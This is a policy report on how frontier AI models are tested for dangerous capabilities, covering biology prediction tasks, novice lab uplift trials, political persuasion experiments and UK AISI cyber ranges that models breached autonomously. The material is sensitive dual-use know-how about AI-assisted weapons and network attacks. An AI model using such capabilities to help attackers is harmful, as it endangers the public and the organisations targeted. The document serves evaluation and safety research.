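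How often a model refuses the same prompts can also change from day to day. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts, ranging from harmless ones to topics that the group thinks developers should block for everyone. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Two testers using the same questions and marking rule on different days could therefore get different raw scores.

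The cleaner solution is to test a helpful-only model, which has no trained refusals to adjust for. OpenAI did this for most of its Critical-level tests, whose questions touch on subjects it has trained its models to decline.

### Tests for new weapons

For the Critical level, which concerns new threats, OpenAI thinks the obstacles include having the original idea and designing a new pathogen. It uses four prediction tasks as proxies for design skill. In each, the model has to predict the results of a completed experiment without having seen them.

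| What the model predicts | Threshold | Astra | Helpful-only version | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 | – | 0.529 |
| How small changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| How well existing bat coronavirus proteins allow entry into cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves with its host (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | – |

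The tests use different scales. The first measures how closely the model's ranking of the variants matches the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288 on this scale. The second measures how much of the variation in the results the model's predictions explain. The third is a composite score. The last penalises a model for giving a low probability to mutations that did appear.

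Astra missed all four thresholds. On the first and third tasks, it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model. Astra had made a large advance in hacking, so skill in one dangerous domain evidently does not bring equal skill in another.

These thresholds have a weaker basis than the ones for High because OpenAI did not derive them from the scores of people who took the tests. It set the first with guidance from experts inside and outside the company, and chose the other three after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the last task, it also considered how well a method could score by noting which mutations had recurred in other runs of the experiment. OpenAI says thresholds for those three tasks are difficult to set, and it expects to change both the methods and the thresholds. Astra's score of 0.42 against a threshold of 0.75 therefore means it is well short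 of what a small panel would find worrying.

There is still a good argument for taking the failures seriously. In the protein task, the model sees the results for about half of the mutations and has to predict the rest, which is much easier than designing something new with no results to learn from. A model that does badly at the easier task probably cannot do the harder one. However, a model could become excellent at predicting the behaviour of one human protein and still be unable to design a pathogen.

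OpenAI's older tests show how a threshold can mislead. In one, models designed stretches of DNA, and the threshold was beating a free design tool 90% of the time. Astra did so 11.27% of the time. A computer model scored the designs instead of a laboratory, so a high score might have meant only that the AI had learned to imitate that model's mistakes. OpenAI is retiring this test, along with another in which unfinished versions of its models had found a clue to the answer.

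All four current tasks deal with design, and none measures whether a model can come up with a good idea for a weapon, which OpenAI also lists among the obstacles. SecureBio's separate tests give some information about wider research skill. The helpful-only version of Astra used published papers to rebuild biological AI models, which reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test of evading screening, one of its answers was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks, although experts doubted that it would work reliably in practice. Its average score on that test barely changed, from 0.726 to 0.728.

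### What the companies concluded

OpenAI's rating for Astra continued an existing policy. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT Agent, launched in July 2025, was the first OpenAI product rated High for biological risk. The rating also covers chemical weapons, but OpenAI prioritizes biology because a biological attack could be more severe, and it uses the biology test results to rate the whole category.

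Anthropic calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and the one for new weapons CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company made the CB-1 decision because Opus 5.5 was about as capable as earlier models that it already treated this way. In its public summaries of these decisions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1.

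For CB-2, Anthropic relied on experts who tried to use Opus 5.5 for difficult research. The model struggled to produce new ideas. It sometimes misdescribed the scientific literature because it had relied on abstracts, and it made errors that users without the right expertise failed to notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace a scarce specialist. A model with these faults could still score well on a troubleshooting test, where the question writer has already found the problem and there is a correct answer.

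Anthropic then used Opus 5.5 as a reference point for other models. It reasoned that Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, was weaker than Opus 5.5 in this area and so could not have reached CB-2 either. It tested the smaller Haiku 5.5 with automated tests alone. This saves a lot of expert time, but an error in judging the strongest model would carry over to the others. The comparison is also imperfect because Haiku 5.5 beat the much stronger Mythos 5.1 on the part of one test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though it struggled to use those predictions.

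Anthropic's safeguards do not follow the two thresholds exactly. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 have the same rating, but Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which also restrict biology research that people could use for good or harm. In practice, Anthropic therefore has something like an intermediate level that its policy does not define.

Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, also fell below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the main evidence. Anthropic had 32 people use the model for 16 hours on hard scientific tasks, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and another involving rare-earth metals. Of these, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above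 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model still cited papers that were only loosely relevant and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas.

The model saved people a great deal of time, by their own account and the graders', but it did not lead them to a workable plan. Anthropic gave more weight to the lack of a workable plan, which fits a threshold about replacing rare experts. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what result would have led to a different one. The question is fair, since a feasibility score of 3 means little unless the company says in advance what score would be too high. He also doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Automated tests don't provide a clear cutoff either, and according to the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic appears to have last added an automated test for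 CB-2 in May 2026.

Google DeepMind starts by estimating expected harm. For Gemini 3 Pro, its leading model in late 2025, it used published research, past cases, expert surveys and staff judgement to identify attacks in which the model might make a serious difference. It called the resulting harm estimates highly uncertain, because there is so little historical data, and used them mainly to decide which scenarios deserved most attention. It found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's critical level. The model's answers were accurate and sometimes useful, but generally not new or complete enough to help an attacker significantly. This finding does not carry over to the Gemini 4 models, which Google released in autumn 2026.

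### Test answers and laboratory work

The obvious objection to all of these tests is that answering a question about an experiment is different from doing one. The person who writes a troubleshooting question chooses the relevant details and describes the failure clearly. A novice in the lab may not notice that anything has gone wrong, or may leave out a crucial fact when asking for help. Even with perfect advice, a novice still needs manual skill, equipment and materials. An expert's score also reflects years of practice, and a model can match that score without being able to pass on any of that practice. OpenAI accepts part of this objection, since it says that further laboratory studies could change its rating of Astra. Trials with novices test this more directly.

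A high score removes one reason for confidence that a model is safe. While models did badly on such tests, a company could argue that they did not know enough to guide a novice through a failed experiment, whatever else the novice needed. It can no longer argue this about a model that scores 56% when the average virologist scores 22%. The company must instead show that some other obstacle remains, such as physical skill or access to materials, and that the model does not weaken it. It therefore makes sense for the test to trigger precautions, even though it cannot prove that a novice would succeed.

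*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the best-known attempt to estimate how much AI raises the danger. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, such as equalling a top team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. It fell to 0.4% if models also had stronger safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

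Most of those questioned did not expect a model to equal the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025, and found that it already had. The forecast was wrong by at least five years. The danger may have arrived early, in which case the higher figure already applies. Or the experts may have expected models to have much broader scientific ability by the time one passed the test, in which case o3 passed without having everything they were worried about. The weaknesses that Anthropic's experts found in much stronger models more than a year later give some support to the second explanation. But those weaknesses concern new weapons, and the survey's fivefold increase did not depend on anyone inventing one.

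## Trials in which people work with and without AI

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with only the other resources they have. Researchers measure it with trials much like those for new medicines, giving AI to some people but not others and comparing the results. Unlike a written test, a trial can show whether a novice who asks a model for help gets an experiment to work.

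### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in a threat model, such as students with almost no laboratory experience. They decide at random who gets AI. If people could choose, the most motivated might all pick AI, and the researchers would mistake the effect of motivation for the effect of the model. The control group has ordinary internet access, since a real attacker would have that anyway, but the researchers block chatbots and the AI summaries in search results.

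Researchers name a primary outcome, the main measure for judging the trial, before they see any results. A long trial produces dozens of measurements, and a few will favour AI by chance, so researchers who chose the measure afterwards could almost always report an effect. Marking is also fairer if the markers do not know who had access to AI.

Participants work on a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed to build a weapon, so someone still has to judge how much of any uplift from AI would carry over to building one.

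Many early trials asked participants only for written plans. A 2025 pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, distinguished uplift in what people know from uplift in what they can do in a laboratory. Its participants had no laboratory experience, and there were too few of them to give statistically significant results.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

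*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of this kind up to that time. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. After giving everyone four hours of training in how to use large language models, Active Site randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Both groups then had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

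The five tasks were to measure tiny volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive through several generations (cell culture), join pieces of DNA into rings called plasmids (molecular cloning), get cells to produce a harmless virus, and measure the amount of RNA in a sample. Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production represented the core steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the primary outcome was whether a participant completed all three. Participants received goals but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

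Two couriers collected the samples and mixed them so that the staff who marked them could not tell which group each came from. After the trial, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production because it had given participants too little DNA to reach the original mark. But it did so before learning who had used AI.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | AI rate divided by internet rate (95% interval) |
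|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core tasks. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time, so the trial found no significant effect on its primary outcome.

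The secondary results tend to favour the AI group. It had a higher completion rate on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. It also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without. That difference is statistically significant on its own (P = 0.025), but the researchers compared four individual tasks, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons.

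In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that models from mid-2025 did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex procedures but may have modestly helped their progress.

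### What "no significant difference" can establish

The researchers had assumed much higher completion rates, 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. A trial with 75 people in each group would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that, with only nine completions in total, one or two lucky participants could change the results.

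Five people in the internet group finished, so at least 13 of the 77 people with AI would have had to finish for the difference to be significant under the trial's own statistical test. That is 17%, or about two and a half times the internet group's rate. If AI had doubled the rate and ten people had finished, the difference would still not have been significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

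The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. Only four of the 77 novices with these models completed the core tasks. If a quarter of such novices could have done so, about 19 would be expected, and a result of only four would be very unlikely. The trial also gave a rough estimate of the share of novices who could complete these tasks without AI, which had been disputed. The estimate is 6.6%, with a plausible range from about 3% to 15%.

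Many experts had expected a large effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would finish without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophic human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right, because the trial could easily have failed to detect a doubling in the share of participants who finished.

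An attacker's task could be harder or easier than the one in the trial. Participants had an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They did the steps as separate exercises, and their virus was simpler to make than influenza. But they had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask another person for help, limits that a determined group would not face.

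### Trials that found uplift

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, described a trial in which non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set of instructions as those using the internet alone, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the success rate with AI was less than 4.7 times the rate without it. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the result would imply a rate of about 54% with AI.

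The institute also reported that novices in its own laboratory studies could succeed at hard tasks when they had access to a model, and that those who used it more did better. It had not yet published the details. The link between heavier use and better results is weak evidence of uplift, because the most motivated people may both use a model more and work harder in the laboratory.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that AI had a large effect on tasks done at a computer ("in silico"). Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through written biology questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, with technical backgrounds, did programming and design tasks with or without it. Across the eight sets of tasks, people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without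 (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that they scored 28% on SecureBio's virology test, against the experts' 22%. This comparison favours the novices, who had ample time, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The written part of the study also had very few participants, some people in the study had tested language models before, and everyone knew whether they had AI. Those weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

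Before either study, Anthropic ran small trials in 2025 in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with and without its models. Zhang and colleagues report that the trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Earlier trials had often involved only eight to ten people. They also tested only planning, so they could not show whether anyone could do the laboratory work.

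### Why the results differ

Both the laboratory trial and the computer-based one gave people o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so the model generation does not explain the gap between their results. The trials differed most in their tasks. When the task is to produce a written answer, a model can write most of it and the novice only has to ask and copy. In the laboratory, the novice has to use the answer to produce a living culture or a correct plasmid, and an error on any of several days can ruin the work.

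The outcome measures differ too. Recording only whether participants complete three hard tasks leaves out any partial progress. A score across many questions gives credit for partial success, so it can detect smaller effects. In the laboratory trial, the clearest signs of uplift appeared in the counts of intermediate steps.

Users' skill matters in both settings. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who were using them, so the novices were losing or overruling good answers. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. Yet people who used AI more did not do measurably better at cell culture, whereas higher scores on a reasoning test predicted success. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became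 more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

The laboratory result has two possible explanations. The novices may have lacked tacit knowledge, which text conveys badly, in which case better models might not help much. Or the models may have given bad advice, which newer ones might not do. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

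In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found strong evidence of bad advice. They concentrated on molecular cloning, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before starting laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having asked for the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made poor hands-on skill look like the cause. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces, and their notebooks showed that they used them. Only 29 people made their last attempt with the right pieces and a suitable method. Measured against those 29, the success rate at the bench was as high as 41%.

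The cell culture results also count against the idea that tacit knowledge was the main barrier. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the participants who had only the internet succeeded at it.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. Newer models therefore probably provide more uplift, at least in the parts of the work that depend on advice. The findings don't show how much more, because a novice can still ignore good advice or carry it out badly.

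### Persuasion

Persuasion is the other dangerous capability that researchers have measured directly on large numbers of people. Trials of persuasion have less need for a stand-in measure, because a change of opinion is itself the effect of concern. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) describes three experiments that tested 19 models on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants in the UK. The researchers, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute, recorded people's views before and after a conversation with a model and compared the change with that in a control group.

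Larger models were more persuasive, but further training aimed at persuasion made a bigger difference than size. The UK AI Security Institute reported that this training let small open models rival much larger and more expensive ones. The instructions given to a model also mattered, and the most effective was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, though this made the model's claims less accurate. According to Beckwith's summary of the findings, *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less than training and instructions.

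In a separate experiment published in the journal Nature, more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that after about six minutes with the pro-Harris version, likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. This is an average change in attitude and does not mean that 3.9% of them would switch their vote. A shift of this size could still matter in a close election, though a campaign would have to get enough people to talk to a chatbot for several minutes.

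Ordinary chatbot use may not have this effect. In two other randomised trials, the UK AI Security Institute compared people who used a chatbot to research political issues with people who searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and the changes were almost the same size. The institute notes that some other studies have found otherwise. The chatbots in the institute's trials were answering questions, whereas researchers in the Science experiments had set them to persuade.

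Of the three largest developers, only Google DeepMind has a manipulation threshold, which requires systematic and substantial changes to beliefs and behaviour. The experiments show that models can change beliefs systematically, but a shift of a few points after one conversation is hard to call "substantial" unless a company says in advance how large and lasting a change would count. The experiments also mostly measured beliefs, not the changes in behaviour that the threshold requires.

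A company that tests only its standard model against such a threshold could greatly underestimate how persuasive a campaign could make it with further training. Small open models can also become highly persuasive this way, so a limit that applies only to the most advanced models would leave much of the danger unaddressed.

### What a trial of newer models would need

Luca Righetti, the other senior author of the laboratory trial, explained in a post for METR (2026) that such trials take too long to keep up with new models. A company usually has a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, and by that autumn the models tested were more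 than a year old. Cost was a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimates for SecureBio's virology test ($0.4 million) and another well-known set of biology questions ($2.9 million).

Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies run on every model. He accepts that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, so it would not work for open-weight models.

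A repeat of the 2025 trial with late-2026 models would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as before, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%. Researchers could instead allow more time, or make the primary outcome how far each person gets, which revealed differences in the 2025 trial that completion rates missed. They would have to name that outcome before starting, so that the data couldn't influence their choice.

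Participants would also need access to model versions without trained refusals, and more practice in getting help from models, using tools that an attacker could use in 2026. A third group using an older or open-weight model would show how much the newest models add to what anyone can already download. Righetti notes that adding another model is straightforward once a trial has recruited its participants.

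Agreeing beforehand on what result would justify stronger safeguards would also help. When Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of people with AI finished, compared with 5% without, the median estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outbreak rose to 0.7%. The forecasters did not expect that result soon. Their median predictions were that 7% of people with AI would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, but they made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how much of the failure in cloning came from bad advice.

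A trial on new weapons would be harder to run. Researchers would have to recruit teams of scarce specialists instead of students and measure their progress on an unsolved problem, without producing dangerous results themselves.

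## Simulated cyberattacks

Hacking is easier to test directly than weapon-making, because a model can attack a practice network without hurting anyone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. It began by asking chatbots questions, then gave models small puzzles in which they had to find security flaws, and now also runs simulated attacks on whole company networks.

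### Narrow tasks and time horizons

AISI's narrow tasks test one skill at a time. Many are "capture the flag" exercises, in which testers hide a piece of text in a deliberately flawed system and the model must find and exploit the flaw to reach it. Marking is simple because the model either produces the text or doesn't. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need, from under a year for apprentice tasks to ten years or more for expert ones. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

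These grades are too coarse to show how fast models are improving, so AISI also estimates time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI then used each model's results on tasks of different lengths to estimate the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes. The figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the model's speed, and it applies only to tasks like AISI's. Models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete some that take people a long time.

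In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons for hacking were doubling every eight months, but in February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months. Over two years, a horizon would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second. Part of the difference may come from the periods the estimates cover. AISI's December 2025 report traced the trend from early 2023, whereas the 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason through a problem before answering.

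Only a few models determine the trend, but the newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them was left out. Other researchers found similar rates. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, estimated 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

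AISI's estimates stopped being reliable in spring 2026 because its tasks had become too easy. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, testers need some tasks that are long enough for it to fail. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). AISI had kept that limit low to compare models over time. Without it, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

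When a model passes every task, its horizon is probably longer than the longest tasks, but the results don't show how much longer. AISI could therefore tell that both models were well ahead of the 4.7-month trend, but not whether progress had permanently sped up. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, or almost two years at 4.7 months each. Mythos Preview was completing every eight-hour task within eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best hacking model of its time, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

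### Attacks on weakly defended networks

A model that can exploit individual flaws may still be unable to carry out a whole attack, which can involve dozens of steps on many machines. Testing this requires a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. In AISI's range "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a company network and must steal data from a protected internal database. The designers built in a 32-step route, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI thinks a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

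In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary office computing, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

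By May, AISI had tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. But the later version also finished Cooling Tower, which had not been completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, and this too suggests that it was stronger. If so, a model's hacking ability can rise between versions that share a name, and a test of an early version may understate the ability of the one the company eventually releases.

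GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so models from more than one company have the skill. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working without supervision.

Both ranges were easier to attack because they had no defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for triggering alarms. At a success rate of 3 in 10, an attacker who can make five independent attempts without consequences has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. On a monitored network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and end the attack. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

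### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and took five months to design, build and secure. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The network had separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that monitored individual machines for attacks. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, nobody deliberately included a route to the goal, and the NCSC's review found no complete route.

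The models had to obtain a login credential that would give them control of the research area. AISI told them the goal and gave no hints. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed; an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, never succeeded.

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours reported in many headlines came from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even at the median cost, an attacker could afford to target many organisations if they had a model without safeguards to block the attacks.

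Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Unlike on its earlier ranges, AISI also saw models respond to an unfamiliar defence by forming hypotheses about how it worked, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools.

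GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be below 100%. If the true rate were 90%, it would succeed 12 times in a row about 28% of the time. At a true rate of 78%, the chance is 0.78^12, or about 5%, and it is smaller at lower rates. The 12 successes therefore give 95% confidence that the true rate is above about 78%. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the equivalent figure is 76%, or about 66% if its interrupted run is counted as a failure.

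These figures assume that the runs were independent, and they apply only to Zero Energy as AISI set it up. All the runs attacked the same hardened network, so they are strong evidence of how reliably the models can break into that network but much weaker evidence of how many others they could break into. AISI would have learned more about the danger to organisations in general by having the models attack a dozen different networks once each, though it would have learned less about the models' consistency.

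### Where the simulation differed from a real network

Zero Energy was easier than AISI had intended because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outer ones. The models still had no passwords. AISI described this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The results therefore show what the models could do once they could reach a company's internal systems, but not whether they could have got that far themselves. This is still a serious test, because companies try to design their networks to withstand an intruder who is already inside. AISI plans to correct the error and to test models from both outside and inside the network.

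AISI had also turned off some Windows security features because they did not work well in the simulation. One of these was Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the machine. Its absence could matter because the goal was itself a login secret, and the test cannot show whether the disabled features would have stopped the models. The machines also lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards.

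The network's security software ran automatically, but no staff or AI system investigated alarms or responded to the attack. The median run by GPT-6 Astra lasted almost two days, long enough that a competent security team might have noticed the intrusion and disconnected the affected machines. AISI did not test whether the models could avoid detection.

AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

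Some features of the simulation may have made the attack harder. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up documentation or download tools. The network had no real employees to trick and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in most companies. It was also small and used no cloud services. AISI points out that this is unusual today, but a cloud-based network could be easier or harder to attack. The goal was only to obtain one administrator's credential, which is a large part of many attacks but is not the same as stealing a company's research or shutting down its operations.

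AISI thinks a larger computing budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). This is a reasonable description of what the models can do on this range, since they succeeded every time with limited resources. It is less convincing as a claim about real attacks, because an attacker would have to get into the network, get around the model's safeguards and deal with defenders, none of which the test included.

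### What the NCSC thinks real organisations should expect

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up but warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks without human help.

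This prediction goes beyond what AISI tested and also depends on the NCSC's knowledge of how organisations protect themselves in practice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, which makes the prediction plausible. The test had no human defenders, but many organisations also have nobody watching their networks overnight. Diario TI reports that Haigh thinks defenders could detect such attacks, but would have to react in time for this to help.

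Haigh advised organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He recommended that they disconnect systems that do not need to be on the internet, fix known flaws within hours instead of days, and take offline any internet-facing system that they cannot update or monitor. He also advised them to protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and practise recovering from an attack. He acknowledged that none of this advice is new, but said it has become more urgent. He expected open-weight models with similar skills during 2027, which leaves little time to replace old systems.

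### Why success can come suddenly

Before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones. GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, finished a much harder range in every uninterrupted run. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026 and that progress still exceeded them.

This is partly because an attack that depends on a chain of steps succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements in reliability can greatly raise the chance of finishing. The table shows the effect on a 32-step range, assuming that every step is equally hard, each succeeds or fails independently, and the first failure ends the attack.

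| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

As reliability rises from 90% to 98%, the average number of completed steps less than triples, but the chance of finishing the attack increases about fifteenfold. An observer who recorded only completed attacks would see a model go from almost always failing to succeeding about half the time.

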